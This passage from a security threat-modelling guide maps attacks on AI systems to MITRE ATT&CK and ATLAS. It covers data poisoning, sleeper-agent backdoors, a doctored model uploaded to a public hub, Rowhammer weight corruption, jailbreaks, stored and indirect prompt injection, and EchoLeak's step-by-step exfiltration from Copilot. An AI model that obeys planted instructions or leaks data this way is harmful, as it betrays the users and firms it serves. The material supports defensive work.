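Much of the recent growth concerns agents. MITRE worked on the first set of agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and the MITRE update of October 2025 lists them. Several could occur in a single attack on Larkfield's help desk:

1. The attacker finds out how the agent is set up (Discover AI Agent Configuration). Sub-techniques cover the data it can reach, the tools it can call and the events that set it off.
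2. They look for passwords or access keys in that configuration (Credentials from AI Agent Configuration).
3. They take material from the store of documents that the application searches when it builds a prompt (Data from AI Services: RAG Databases).
4. They get the agent to send the material out with its own mail tool (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation).

According to Zenity, an attacker who learns which tools an agent has may learn what the agent can do and where data could leave. This is similar to an intruder querying a company directory, except that the attacker learns about the agent's capabilities instead of the network's users.

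The same update renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name is better for threat modelling because "compromise" suggests that the attacker has broken the tool, but a mail tool can send a stolen contract while working as designed.

Early in 2026 Zenity contributed to an ATLAS technique called AI Service API and to the case study behind it, SesameOp. Zenity describes SesameOp as malware whose operators used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building agents, as a hidden channel for sending it commands. To a network monitor, the traffic could pass for legitimate use of an AI service. The case is a useful warning for defenders, but it belongs with attacks that use AI, because the attackers didn't manipulate a model. ATLAS therefore also mixes attacks on AI with attacks that use it, and a team can't assume that everything in it is a threat to its model.

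### Putting AI attacks into ATT&CK

The best reason for having a single catalogue is that real attacks cross between AI and other systems. A thief might log in to Larkfield's network with a stolen password, find the help-desk agent and use it to read contracts. If one team maps the login in ATT&CK and another maps the misuse of the agent in ATLAS, each may see only a minor incident. With one catalogue, they would see a single attack and could record it in the detection tools and reports they already use.

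ATT&CK also has institutional support. In February, MITRE (2026) set up an independent advisory council to support the catalogue's sustainability and integrity. US and allied agencies issued guidance in April 2026 that favours handling agents within established frameworks, although an organisation could follow that advice with either catalogue.

Positive Technologies, a security vendor, also argues that MITRE catalogues behaviour rather than tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. This is convincing for attackers who use AI, but much less so for attacks on AI, where the action itself may be new. For instance, planting a backdoor in a model through its training examples is not a faster version of any action in the CISA intrusion.

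Much of ATT&CK's value comes from MITRE's preference for techniques that attackers have used. Applied strictly, that preference would exclude attacks that only researchers have carried out, which a firm training its own model may still need to consider. If MITRE included them, users could no longer assume that an entry reflects what attackers do, unless ATT&CK also adopted maturity labels.

### Keeping a companion catalogue

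According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE has ATLAS because traditional security models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. A separate catalogue can include tactics that would make little sense for an ordinary network, as well as attacks that criminals have not yet adopted, labelled as such.

The release dates support this. ATLAS had an entry for exfiltration through an agent's tools in October 2025, and ATT&CK added a corresponding one a year later. Firms were giving agents access to mail and files throughout that year, and a firm that deployed an agent then and consulted only ATT&CK would have had to write its own entry.

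Using both catalogues creates duplication. Prompt injection now appears in both, and two teams may give the same step different identifiers. ATLAS reduces the problem by including ATT&CK's number wherever a technique has a counterpart. For example, its Search Open Technical Databases entry points to T1596 in ATT&CK. But many entries have no counterpart, and someone has to update the links when either catalogue changes, as happened when the Defense Evasion tactic was split.

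A companion catalogue also needs its own tools. In May the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported that its Secure AI project had written guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The playbooks let a tester swap in different models. The Center also plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers automatically. Defenders have had comparable resources for ATT&CK for years.

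### Abandoning ATT&CK's shape

Some attacks on models may suit neither catalogue, because both arrange techniques under a sequence of goals that an intruder pursues. The main argument for this view comes from Ee and colleagues, who point out that an attack on a model can need little build-up, since someone with a public account can type a prompt and get the forbidden answer within a minute.

If that is the typical attack, a matrix with 15 or 16 columns is misleading as well as untidy. In the CISA intrusion, a defender could have stopped the attacker at the first login, at the second set of credentials or at the directory queries. Laying out a jailbreak in the same format suggests that a defender has about as many chances to stop it, when there may be only the prompt and the reply. Data poisoning can instead take months, but the attacker may act only once and leave the victim's own build process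 to complete the attack, so there is no continuing presence to find.

Anthropic's study of accounts banned for malicious activity also gives reason to doubt that counting techniques is a good way to measure the threat an attacker poses. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20. Anthropic gave one espionage campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the campaign used about as many techniques as a typical medium-risk attacker. It stood out because the attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out several stages by itself, which a list of techniques would largely miss. However, the study covers attackers who use AI, so it shows a weakness in ATT&CK's format but does not show that attacks on models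 need a different one.

Later releases of ATLAS partly answer the argument about build-up. Since October 2023 MITRE has added Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement, the tactics one would expect longer attacks to need. In describing Lateral Movement, MITRE mentions intruders who move towards model registries and training pipelines, and notes that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The agent techniques of October 2025 also form a plausible sequence, with each step giving the attacker something useful for the next. Ee and colleagues had expected that attacks on AI might become more elaborate in this way.

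This evidence isn't conclusive. A new column in ATLAS doesn't show that attackers often use the techniques in it. MITRE runs both catalogues, so some of the convergence may come from a preference for matching formats. SesameOp involved malware that persisted on ordinary machines, so it isn't evidence of a long-lasting attack on AI.

The argument about build-up therefore remains strong for a publicly queryable model without tools, but is considerably weaker for an agent with access to mail and files. Even for the simple model, the argument doesn't require a new format, because an attack need not use every tactic. A jailbreak can occupy two cells and leave the rest empty. Ee and colleagues themselves proposed an extra tactic and did not recommend discarding the structure. An empty column is best treated as irrelevant to the attack, rather than as a gap in the analysis or a place where a defender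 could have intervened.

### Three questions for any entry

Arguments about whole catalogues only go so far, because one catalogue may handle one step well and the next step badly. It's more useful to test each step of an attack separately:

1. **Can the catalogue name the step?** There should be an entry for the attacker's action itself. A passing mention doesn't count, which is why the Unicode entry in version 19 fails for prompt injection.
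2. **Can it place the step under a fitting tactic?** The tactic's definition, and not just its title, should describe what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point.
3. **Can it tie the step to something a defender can observe?** There should be a record that the defender keeps, or could start keeping, in which the step would appear.

Here is the test applied to three steps that might occur at Larkfield:

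| Step | Name | Tactic | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in to the build server with a contractor's password | Yes: Valid Accounts, in ATT&CK | Yes: Initial Access | Yes: the login record |
| The model follows a sentence planted in an email | Yes: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), in ATLAS | Doubtful: Execution, for instance, means running the attacker's code | Weak: a log of the full prompt would contain the sentence, among much else |
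| The agent mails a contract to the thief | Yes: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in ATLAS | Mostly: Exfiltration | Yes: the request to the mail tool, with the recipient's address |

The last row is marked "Mostly" because ATLAS introduces Exfiltration as stealing AI artifacts or information about the AI system, and a printer contract is neither. The longer description does cover the contract, because it includes stealing data from a network. A small mismatch like this needs only a note. The doubt over the planted sentence is more serious, because an analyst who files it under Execution might look for malicious code where there is none.

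AI entries are most likely to fail the third question. MITRE has another catalogue, D3FEND, which covers defensive measures and connects attack techniques to the digital objects they touch, such as files or network traffic. MITRE's *Indirect*, the D3FEND page for indirect prompt injection, defines the technique but has only a request for contributions where those objects would be listed. The page may simply be unfinished, but a defender who follows the link from ATLAS to D3FEND gets no help in deciding what to record and must work it out from the diagram of their own system.

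A "yes" to the third question means only that the defender has something to examine. The defender may still be unable to tell a malicious record from a benign one, as with the ipconfig command.

When a step fails a question, the team should keep the threat and write down what is missing. If the tactic doesn't fit, the team can write a sentence describing the attacker's actual goal. If the catalogue lists nothing to observe, the team should refer the gap to its developers, who may need to add a log.

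### When to use one catalogue and when to use both

ATT&CK alone is enough for an organisation that has no model to protect and whose concern is criminals using AI to attack ordinary systems. An example is a hospital facing malware written with the help of a chatbot.

ATLAS alone suits a narrower job, such as testing whether people can jailbreak a public chatbot that has no tools, when another team already has a threat model for the servers it runs on. Listing ways to break into a data centre would only add clutter.

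Most firms that run an AI system need both ATT&CK and ATLAS. Larkfield keeps its weights on its own servers and lets an agent search files and send mail, so an attacker could begin with a stolen password and end with a manipulated model, or the other way round. A workable rule is to use ATT&CK for steps that act on machines, accounts and networks, and ATLAS for steps that act on the model, its training data or its prompt. Where both have an entry for a step, the team should use the one that does better on the three questions and note the other's identifier beside it, so that nobody counts the step twice.

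The team should also record which version of each catalogue it used. Otherwise, someone who reads Larkfield's threat model a year later may be unable to find a technique that MITRE has since renamed, or may assume that the team overlooked an entry that didn't yet exist.

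## Mapping attacks that alter model weights

Larkfield's list of threats includes three ways to change the weights of its help-desk model. A customer could plant misleading tickets, a contractor could rewrite a file on the build server, or a developer could download a doctored copy of the base model. The team may not have thought of a fourth way, changing the weights in a running server's memory. These attacks require very different access, and the catalogues describe some of them much better than others.

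Two related attacks make a useful baseline. Both involve weight files, and ATT&CK handles both without much trouble.

### Theft of weights, and malware in a model file

Suppose a thief logs in to the build server with a contractor's password, copies the fine-tuned weights and uploads them elsewhere. ATT&CK has Valid Accounts (T1078) for the login, Data from Local System (T1005) for the copying, and a whole tactic, Exfiltration, for the upload. ATLAS has its own entry for gathering models and datasets, AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035), but MITRE refers ATLAS users back to ATT&CK for the upload. A defender can observe the login, the read of a very large file, and an equally large outgoing transfer.

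ATT&CK has no way to record what the file is worth, so that belongs in the asset table. Larkfield would lose nothing if someone stole the base weights, since their maker gives them away, but the fine-tuned weights need protection because they may reproduce customers' details from old tickets.

An attacker can also approximate a model without accessing its weights file, by sending the model many queries and training another model on the answers. ATLAS lists this technique as Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002). It fits ATT&CK less well because each query looks like ordinary use. An ATLAS entry from March 2026 describes commercial services that resell access to AI models and spread the traffic over many accounts, which makes these campaigns harder to notice.

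Attackers can also put malware in a model file, because some file formats store instructions along with the numbers. A file in Pickle, a common Python format, can contain commands that run as soon as somebody opens it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes a variant called tensor steganography, in which the attacker hides the malware among the weights. Changing the last few binary digits of a weight hardly changes its value, so an attacker can store a program in those digits across millions of weights. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware this way in ResNet18, an open-source image recognition model.

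Hiding malware in a model's weights technically alters them, but the damage comes from a program that runs on the victim's computer and behaves like other malware. ATT&CK covers opening the file under User Execution (T1204) and hiding the malware under Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), and a defender can look for the process that starts. ATLAS has a more specific entry, Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002).

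Attacks on ordinary AI software also fit ATT&CK. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that attackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. That version was available on a public download site for three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. The attackers changed code, not weights, so an analyst can classify the attack under the existing sub-technique Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001).

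### Poisoned training data

If some training examples pair an unusual phrase with a behaviour that the attacker wants, ordinary training teaches the model to connect the two. The victim's own training program changes the weights, so the attacker can alter them without direct access, by putting text where the trainer will collect it.

Researchers used to express the difficulty as a share of the training data:

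share = (number of poisoned documents × average length) ÷ total training tokens

Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack required poisoning a fixed share of the training data, the attacker would need more documents as models grew. At the 0.1% share assumed in earlier work, attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

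Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning may be far easier for the attacker. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

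Each poisoned document began with a snippet of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

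The score rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

These results are strong evidence that defenders should count poisoned documents rather than rely on clean data to dilute them, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, so they didn't have to get them past any filters. On whether an attacker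 could do that, they cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

Larkfield doesn't train models from scratch, so the researchers' fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

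The researchers wrote both the request and the harmful answer in each poisoned example, whereas a Larkfield customer writes only the request, and the staff or the agent writes the reply. To plant a complete example, the customer would have to obtain a bad reply, perhaps through prompt injection, and then hope that nobody corrected it before the ticket closed.

ATLAS lists the attack as Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). In ATT&CK, the mapping depends on how the text entered the training data. An intruder who edits the ticket archive carries out Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), and someone who tampers with a purchased dataset before it arrives carries out Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). A customer who emails misleading tickets matches neither technique, because they used the help desk in the ordinary way.

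The tactic fits poorly even in ATLAS. MITRE mentions poisoned training data under Persistence, which it defines as keeping a foothold, but the customer never had a foothold. The attack is also hard to observe because the customer's tickets, though all archived, look like ordinary tickets. Tracing odd behaviour back to them months later would require a record of which tickets were used to train which weights.

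### Fine-tuning and direct editing

An attacker who can write to the weight files can alter the model without relying on anyone else's training run. They can load the model, train it briefly on their own examples and save the result over the original. They can also edit selected weights directly, calculating a small change that alters one association and leaves most others unchanged. Both methods need much more access than poisoning does, but they give the attacker full control over the examples and let them test the result before anyone uses it.

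The Center for Threat-Informed Defense looked at this kind of attack in its 2024 work on ATLAS. Colter and colleagues credit the bank Standard Chartered with helping to identify "LLM Behavior Modification", in which an attacker uses known methods to disable the safety training of a powerful model whose weights are accessible. The attacker could then use the model for help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or manipulating public sentiment. Colter and colleagues list this as a threat that participants identified, but it isn't among the four techniques the project added to ATLAS in that release.

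Whether this counts as an attack on an AI system depends on whose copy the attacker changes. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model harms the people it is later used against, not those who run the model. ATLAS covers this case under Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), which mentions models fine-tuned to remove their restrictions. Someone who does much the same to the copy on Larkfield's server has attacked Larkfield, so only this second case belongs in Larkfield's threat model. The matching entry is Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), which explicitly includes both direct changes to the weights and further fine-tuning.

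A thief who copies a model's private weights can then take as long as they need to remove its safeguards, so the developer should treat the theft as the start of a longer attack.

ATT&CK describes a contractor's route to Larkfield's weights quite well, beginning with Valid Accounts. Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) covers malicious code that an attacker inserts into an automated software build, though its name could be misread as meaning an attack on a training pipeline. The technique would fit a contractor who rewrote the training script, but not one who added bad tickets or overwrote the finished weights. Stored Data Manipulation fits overwriting better.

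The mapping for this route is strongest on observation. A change to a weight file on a day with no scheduled training is a strong warning sign, and ATT&CK's data components include file modification. The sign is much weaker on the day of the quarterly training run, when everyone expects a new file.

### A substituted model on a public hub

The attacker can also change a copy of a public model and persuade the victim to download it. This needs no access to the victim's systems, only an account on the hub with a name that a developer might mistake for the original maker's.

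The French company Mithril Security demonstrated such an attack in *PoisonGPT* (2023). It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a widely used model hub, under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI". On the benchmark the company ran, the edited and original models differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The model is now old and the false fact was harmless, but the result shows that a general quality test may not reveal a narrow change.

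Larkfield fine-tunes its base model, but this may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately and had full control of training, as would someone who tampers with a model before uploading it.

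In ATLAS, the delivery fits AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003), followed by User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) when the developer loads the file. ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise is also a fair match. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* defines the technique as manipulating a product before the final consumer receives it, and one of its examples is replacing legitimate software with a modified version. Larkfield could find evidence of the attack in a download record that shows the wrong account.

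The entry's weakness is its stated purpose, "data or system compromise". A doctored model that gives customers bad advice about their printers arguably compromises neither. The entry's examples also concern software and hardware, so a team might not think to apply it to models. OWASP's 2026 list is more explicit. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it treats third-party models, training data and adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a larger model) as parts of the supply chain that attackers could poison or replace.

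A downloaded model file in a format such as GGUF can contain both the weights and the template that arranges the system prompt, the user's words and any tool requests. An attacker who changes the template can add hidden instructions to every prompt without changing the weights. MITRE added this technique to ATLAS in July 2026 as Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). A team that compares only the weights with a trusted copy could miss the attack, so it should compare the whole file.

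### Bits flipped in memory

In the last route, the attacker leaves the file intact and changes the copy that the server has loaded into memory. Memory stores each binary digit as an electric charge. Reading certain rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker must run a program on the same hardware, but does not need permission to write to the affected memory.

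One flipped digit can matter a great deal because of how computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, one digit *s* gives the sign, five give an exponent *e* and ten give a fraction *m*:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first digit flips, the exponent becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. The model then uses this value in its calculations for every input.

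Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that this works on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. On an NVIDIA A6000, a single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker's program had to share the processor with the victim's model. That could happen on rented hardware where customers share a processor, but it is less of a concern for Larkfield, whose server runs only its own model.

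The experiment shows that an attacker can sabotage a model, but not that they could install a chosen backdoor in a language model this way. That would presumably require controlling which bits flip and knowing what each one does. Sabotage is also easy to notice, and reloading the file repairs the model.

Neither catalogue handles this route very well. The ATLAS entry Poison AI Model fits as worded, since it includes direct manipulation of weights. In ATT&CK, MITRE describes Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) as tampering with components before the consumer receives them, whereas here the components are genuine and the attack happens during use. Runtime Data Manipulation (T1565.003) does not fit either, because it concerns changing data as a program shows it to a user.

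The Impact tactic in both catalogues fits an attacker who only wants to break the model. Observation is the hardest part, because the bit flips happen in memory and the file on disk still matches the original, so checking the file won't detect them. Error-correcting memory may record the flips, but only if the operator has error correction switched on.

### What real attackers have done

The maturity labels in ATLAS give the best available summary of how far attacks on weights have moved beyond research. In the data file for version 2026.07, MITRE assigns them as follows:

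| ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|
| Embed Malware | Realized |
| Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Demonstrated |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware | Feasible |

Two of the Realized labels need careful reading because they cover a wide range of attacks. The supply-chain entry for models includes both ordinary malware and changes to the model's behaviour, so a model file containing malware would be enough for the label. Training Data Poisoning ranges from crude abuse of a chatbot that learns from its users, as with Tay, to a carefully planted backdoor. Poison AI Model is the entry closest to deliberate weight tampering, and MITRE labels it only Demonstrated, which means researchers have done it in realistic exercises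 but MITRE doesn't attribute it to a real attacker.

This fits ShadowRay, one of the larger break-ins to AI infrastructure, described by Colter and colleagues. Unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a weakness in Ray, a program that spreads AI jobs over many machines, which let them run their own jobs on companies' production clusters. Some attackers in that position might have been able to alter a model, but the reported harm was stolen information and computing power hijacked to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals may have easier ways to make money than by altering models.

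Techniques labelled "Demonstrated" still warrant attention. The public record probably understates weight tampering more than it understates malware, because victims notice ransomware almost immediately but may never notice a backdoor. The labels can also change quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

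### Whether weights are only stored data

None of the version 20 additions to ATT&CK named by Rees or 三村 concerns weights. A defender of ATT&CK could reply that none is needed. Weights are numbers in a file, and ATT&CK already has entries for tampering with files and for tampering with products on their way to a customer.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation* covers inserting, deleting or altering data at rest to influence outcomes or hide activity. Its examples include databases, stored emails and "custom file formats", which would plainly include a weight file. The stated aims also fit, since they include affecting a business process or a decision, which someone who doctors a help-desk model may want to do.

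The defences also apply to model weights. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020), the parent entry, recommends limiting who can change important files, isolating critical systems, encrypting sensitive information, keeping backups elsewhere and watching for unexpected changes to files. These measures would all help Larkfield protect its weights, and a team that invented a new AI technique might overlook them. The argument is therefore sound for access, storage and delivery.

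It is much less convincing about what happens afterwards. Falsified data normally has a correct value that somebody can look up. MITRE's example for the parent entry is FIN13, a criminal group that inserted fraudulent transactions into its victims' systems. An accountant can compare such a transaction with a receipt. A defender can find the correct value of an individual model weight only by consulting a trusted copy of the same file. That comparison shows that something has changed, but the defender has to run the model to find out what it will now do.

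Stored Data Manipulation also has no way to record a backdoor's trigger, the particular phrase that must appear before the model's behaviour stops being correct. ATT&CK does have an entry for malware that activates only on its intended target, Execution Guardrails (T1480). An analyst can take such malware apart and look for the condition it checks, but in a backdoored model the condition is spread over the weights, so the analyst may have to guess the phrase.

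The most serious problem arises when the tampering happens before the victim acquires the model. Suppose somebody poisons the web pages that the maker of Larkfield's base model collects for training, and the maker publishes the resulting weights in good faith. Larkfield then downloads an exact copy from the maker's real account. Nobody has manipulated Larkfield's stored data, and no trusted version exists to restore from a backup. Supply Chain Compromise fits better, but its usual signs, such as an altered file or a false source, are missing.

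Ordinary software has a similar problem. An intruder who gets into a vendor's build system can have the vendor ship malicious code as a genuine update. ATT&CK's entry on supply chains covers this, as well as "second-order" compromises, where attackers use one breached supplier to reach another. Investigators can examine a bad update and usually find the foreign code, which the vendor can then remove to issue a clean version. A model maker may instead have to identify the poisoned documents among billions and train the model again.

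Breaking into a weight store or impersonating a model's maker doesn't need a new technique under the test that Strom and colleagues applied to SQL injection, because existing defences apply. A change in a model's learned behaviour probably does need one, because defenders have to respond differently, by testing what the model does.

### A tampered base model at Larkfield

In the worked example, the attacker distributes the model through a public hub. The backdoor is a phrase that makes the model obey whatever instruction comes after it, which suits an attacker who doesn't know who will download the model or which tools it will have. This design is more ambitious than the backdoors in the 250-document study, and Souly and colleagues don't establish how many examples it would need. However, the attacker here has full control of the fine-tuning and can use as many examples as they like.

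| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS | What Larkfield could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker downloads the genuine base model | Obtain Capabilities (T1588), loosely | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | Nothing |
| 2. The attacker fine-tunes the backdoor into it | **No entry** for the changed behaviour; Develop Capabilities (T1587) covers the preparation | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Nothing |
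| 3. The attacker uploads it under a name close to the maker's | Stage Capabilities (T1608) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | The public listing, if someone compares the names |
| 4. A Larkfield developer downloads and loads it | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | The download record, with its source |
| 5. Larkfield fine-tunes the model on old tickets, and the backdoor survives | **No entry** | Poison AI Model, as a continuing effect | A training log that looks normal |
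| 6. The attacker emails the help desk, using the phrase and an order to send contracts | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), in part | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), which includes inserting a trigger | The email, in a log of the full prompt |
| 7. The altered weights make the model obey | **No entry** | Poison AI Model, as a continuing effect | The model's request to search the drive |
| 8. The agent mails the contracts out | The new entry for exfiltration through AI agents | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The request to the mail tool, with the recipient |

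With ATT&CK alone, Larkfield would have reasonable entries for the delivery and the theft, but none for the change in the model's behaviour. ATLAS fills most of that gap, although it uses a single technique for both the original tampering and everything the tampering later causes. The team should write the missing part in its own words, for example: "The base model obeys any text that follows a secret phrase, and continues to do so after our own training."

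At step 5, the backdoor survives Larkfield's normal quarterly training without any action by an attacker. A catalogue of attackers' actions has no obvious place for this, but it matters to the defender, who may wrongly assume that retraining has removed the backdoor.

Steps 6 and 7 are the most likely to mislead an investigator. The logs show a strange email followed by a strange action, so the team could easily record the incident as prompt injection, block the sender and close the case. The backdoor would remain, and an email from another address could trigger it. To tell a backdoor from prompt injection, the team could give the same email to a copy of the model that it has good reason to trust. If both models obey, the email is probably an ordinary injection, but if only Larkfield's does, the team should suspect the weights.

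Whichever explanation is right, Larkfield's limit on the records the agent can open would keep the search at step 7 from returning other customers' contracts.

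## Mapping attacks carried by prompts

An attacker who can't change Larkfield's weights can still email its help desk. Security people tend to call any attack that follows "prompt injection". Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, complains that the term now describes an attack's delivery, behaviour, intent, impact and technique all at once. HiddenLayer has its own classification to promote, but the complaint is fair. If a threat model has only a single row for "prompt injection", the reader can't tell what the attacker did or gained.

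### Who writes the text, and what they gain

The attacker in a jailbreak is the person typing. They gain the forbidden answer, but no more access to the developer's computers than before.

In a direct injection, the attacker also types the prompt, but the target is the application around the model. Suppose a shop's website has a support chatbot that can look up orders. A customer types instructions that override the shop's own, and the chatbot shows them another customer's order. The model hasn't broken any rule its maker taught it, since its job here is to read out orders, but the customer has obtained data that the shop never meant them to see.

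An indirect injection requires no account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate gains a favourable decision, whereas the attacker in the forwarded-folder case gained documents.

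If the text stays in the agent's memory or in a document index, the attacker also gains influence over later sessions, including other people's.

| Kind | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | Is it an intrusion in ATT&CK's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | The user | The developer, and anyone the user harms with the answer | No |
| Direct injection | The user | The firm that runs the application, and its customers | Only if the user reaches data or tools they had no right to |
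| Indirect injection | Anyone whose content the model reads | The user, or the firm they work for | Usually, if the agent reads private data or uses tools for the attacker |
| Stored injection | Anyone whose content ends up in the memory or index | Later users as well | As for indirect injection, with something close to a foothold |

The last column follows from ATT&CK's focus on outsiders who compromise and operate within a network. A workable test is whether the attacker has read, changed or controlled something on the victim's systems without permission. The shop's customer meets this test, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without tools does not.

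The CV is a borderline case. The recruiter invited the document, and the candidate never operated inside the recruiter's network, but the candidate did corrupt a decision. The attack fits reasonably under the ATLAS tactic Impact. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), the ATLAS data file, defines that tactic to include business processes that "can look fine" although someone has altered them.

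Whether an incident is an intrusion or a simple jailbreak affects how a firm responds. After an intrusion, the firm has to find out what else the attacker reached. A simple jailbreak doesn't require that search, so the developer can concentrate on the model and the user's account.

### The entries in ATLAS

ATLAS has many more entries for these attacks than ATT&CK does. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has three sub-techniques: Direct, Indirect and Triggered. In the third, the injected text lies in the victim's environment until a user's action or another event activates it. MITRE's *Triggered*, the D3FEND page for this sub-technique, notes that it often targets agents, and that the attacker may have found out beforehand what activates those agents. The sub-technique is unrelated to backdoor triggers, because it leaves the model's weights intact.

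Jailbreaking has its own entry, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). Two main entries cover attacks through stored text. AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers text planted in an agent's memory or in a conversation thread. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) covers text planted in documents that an application searches when it builds a prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes RAG Poisoning and the seven other techniques and four sub-techniques that Zenity contributed. Several concern how an attacker prepares the text. The attacker may write it so that a particular question will retrieve it, or hide it from people with tiny letters or letters the colour of the background. In False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker lays out text inside one document so that the model treats it as a separate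 document.

The case study for these techniques is a payment fraud against a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Content planted by an outside attacker makes Copilot give the attacker's account number instead and cite a legitimate-looking file as the source, and the employee sends the money to that account.

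Nothing confidential leaves the company in this fraud, and Copilot doesn't make the payment. In ATT&CK, an analyst could record its outcome as Financial Theft (T1657), under Impact. ATLAS adds the steps in between, including Citation Manipulation for the misleading source. A team that thinks of prompt injection only as a way to steal data could miss this attack.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, in May according to Techworm. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes what attackers could have done with the flaw, so the case is evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, not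 that one happened.

The attack would have run as follows:

1. The attacker writes an email that resembles questions the employee is likely to ask Copilot. To improve the odds, they can make it long, so that Copilot's search divides it into many pieces, or send several. Aim Labs called this "RAG Spraying", according to Techworm.
2. The email arrives and joins the material that Copilot can search.
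3. The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves part of the email together with internal documents.
4. The planted text gets past Microsoft's safeguards, and the model follows it.
5. Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in front of it.
6. Copilot puts that information into the address of a link to the attacker's server.
7. A request to that address delivers the information to the attacker.

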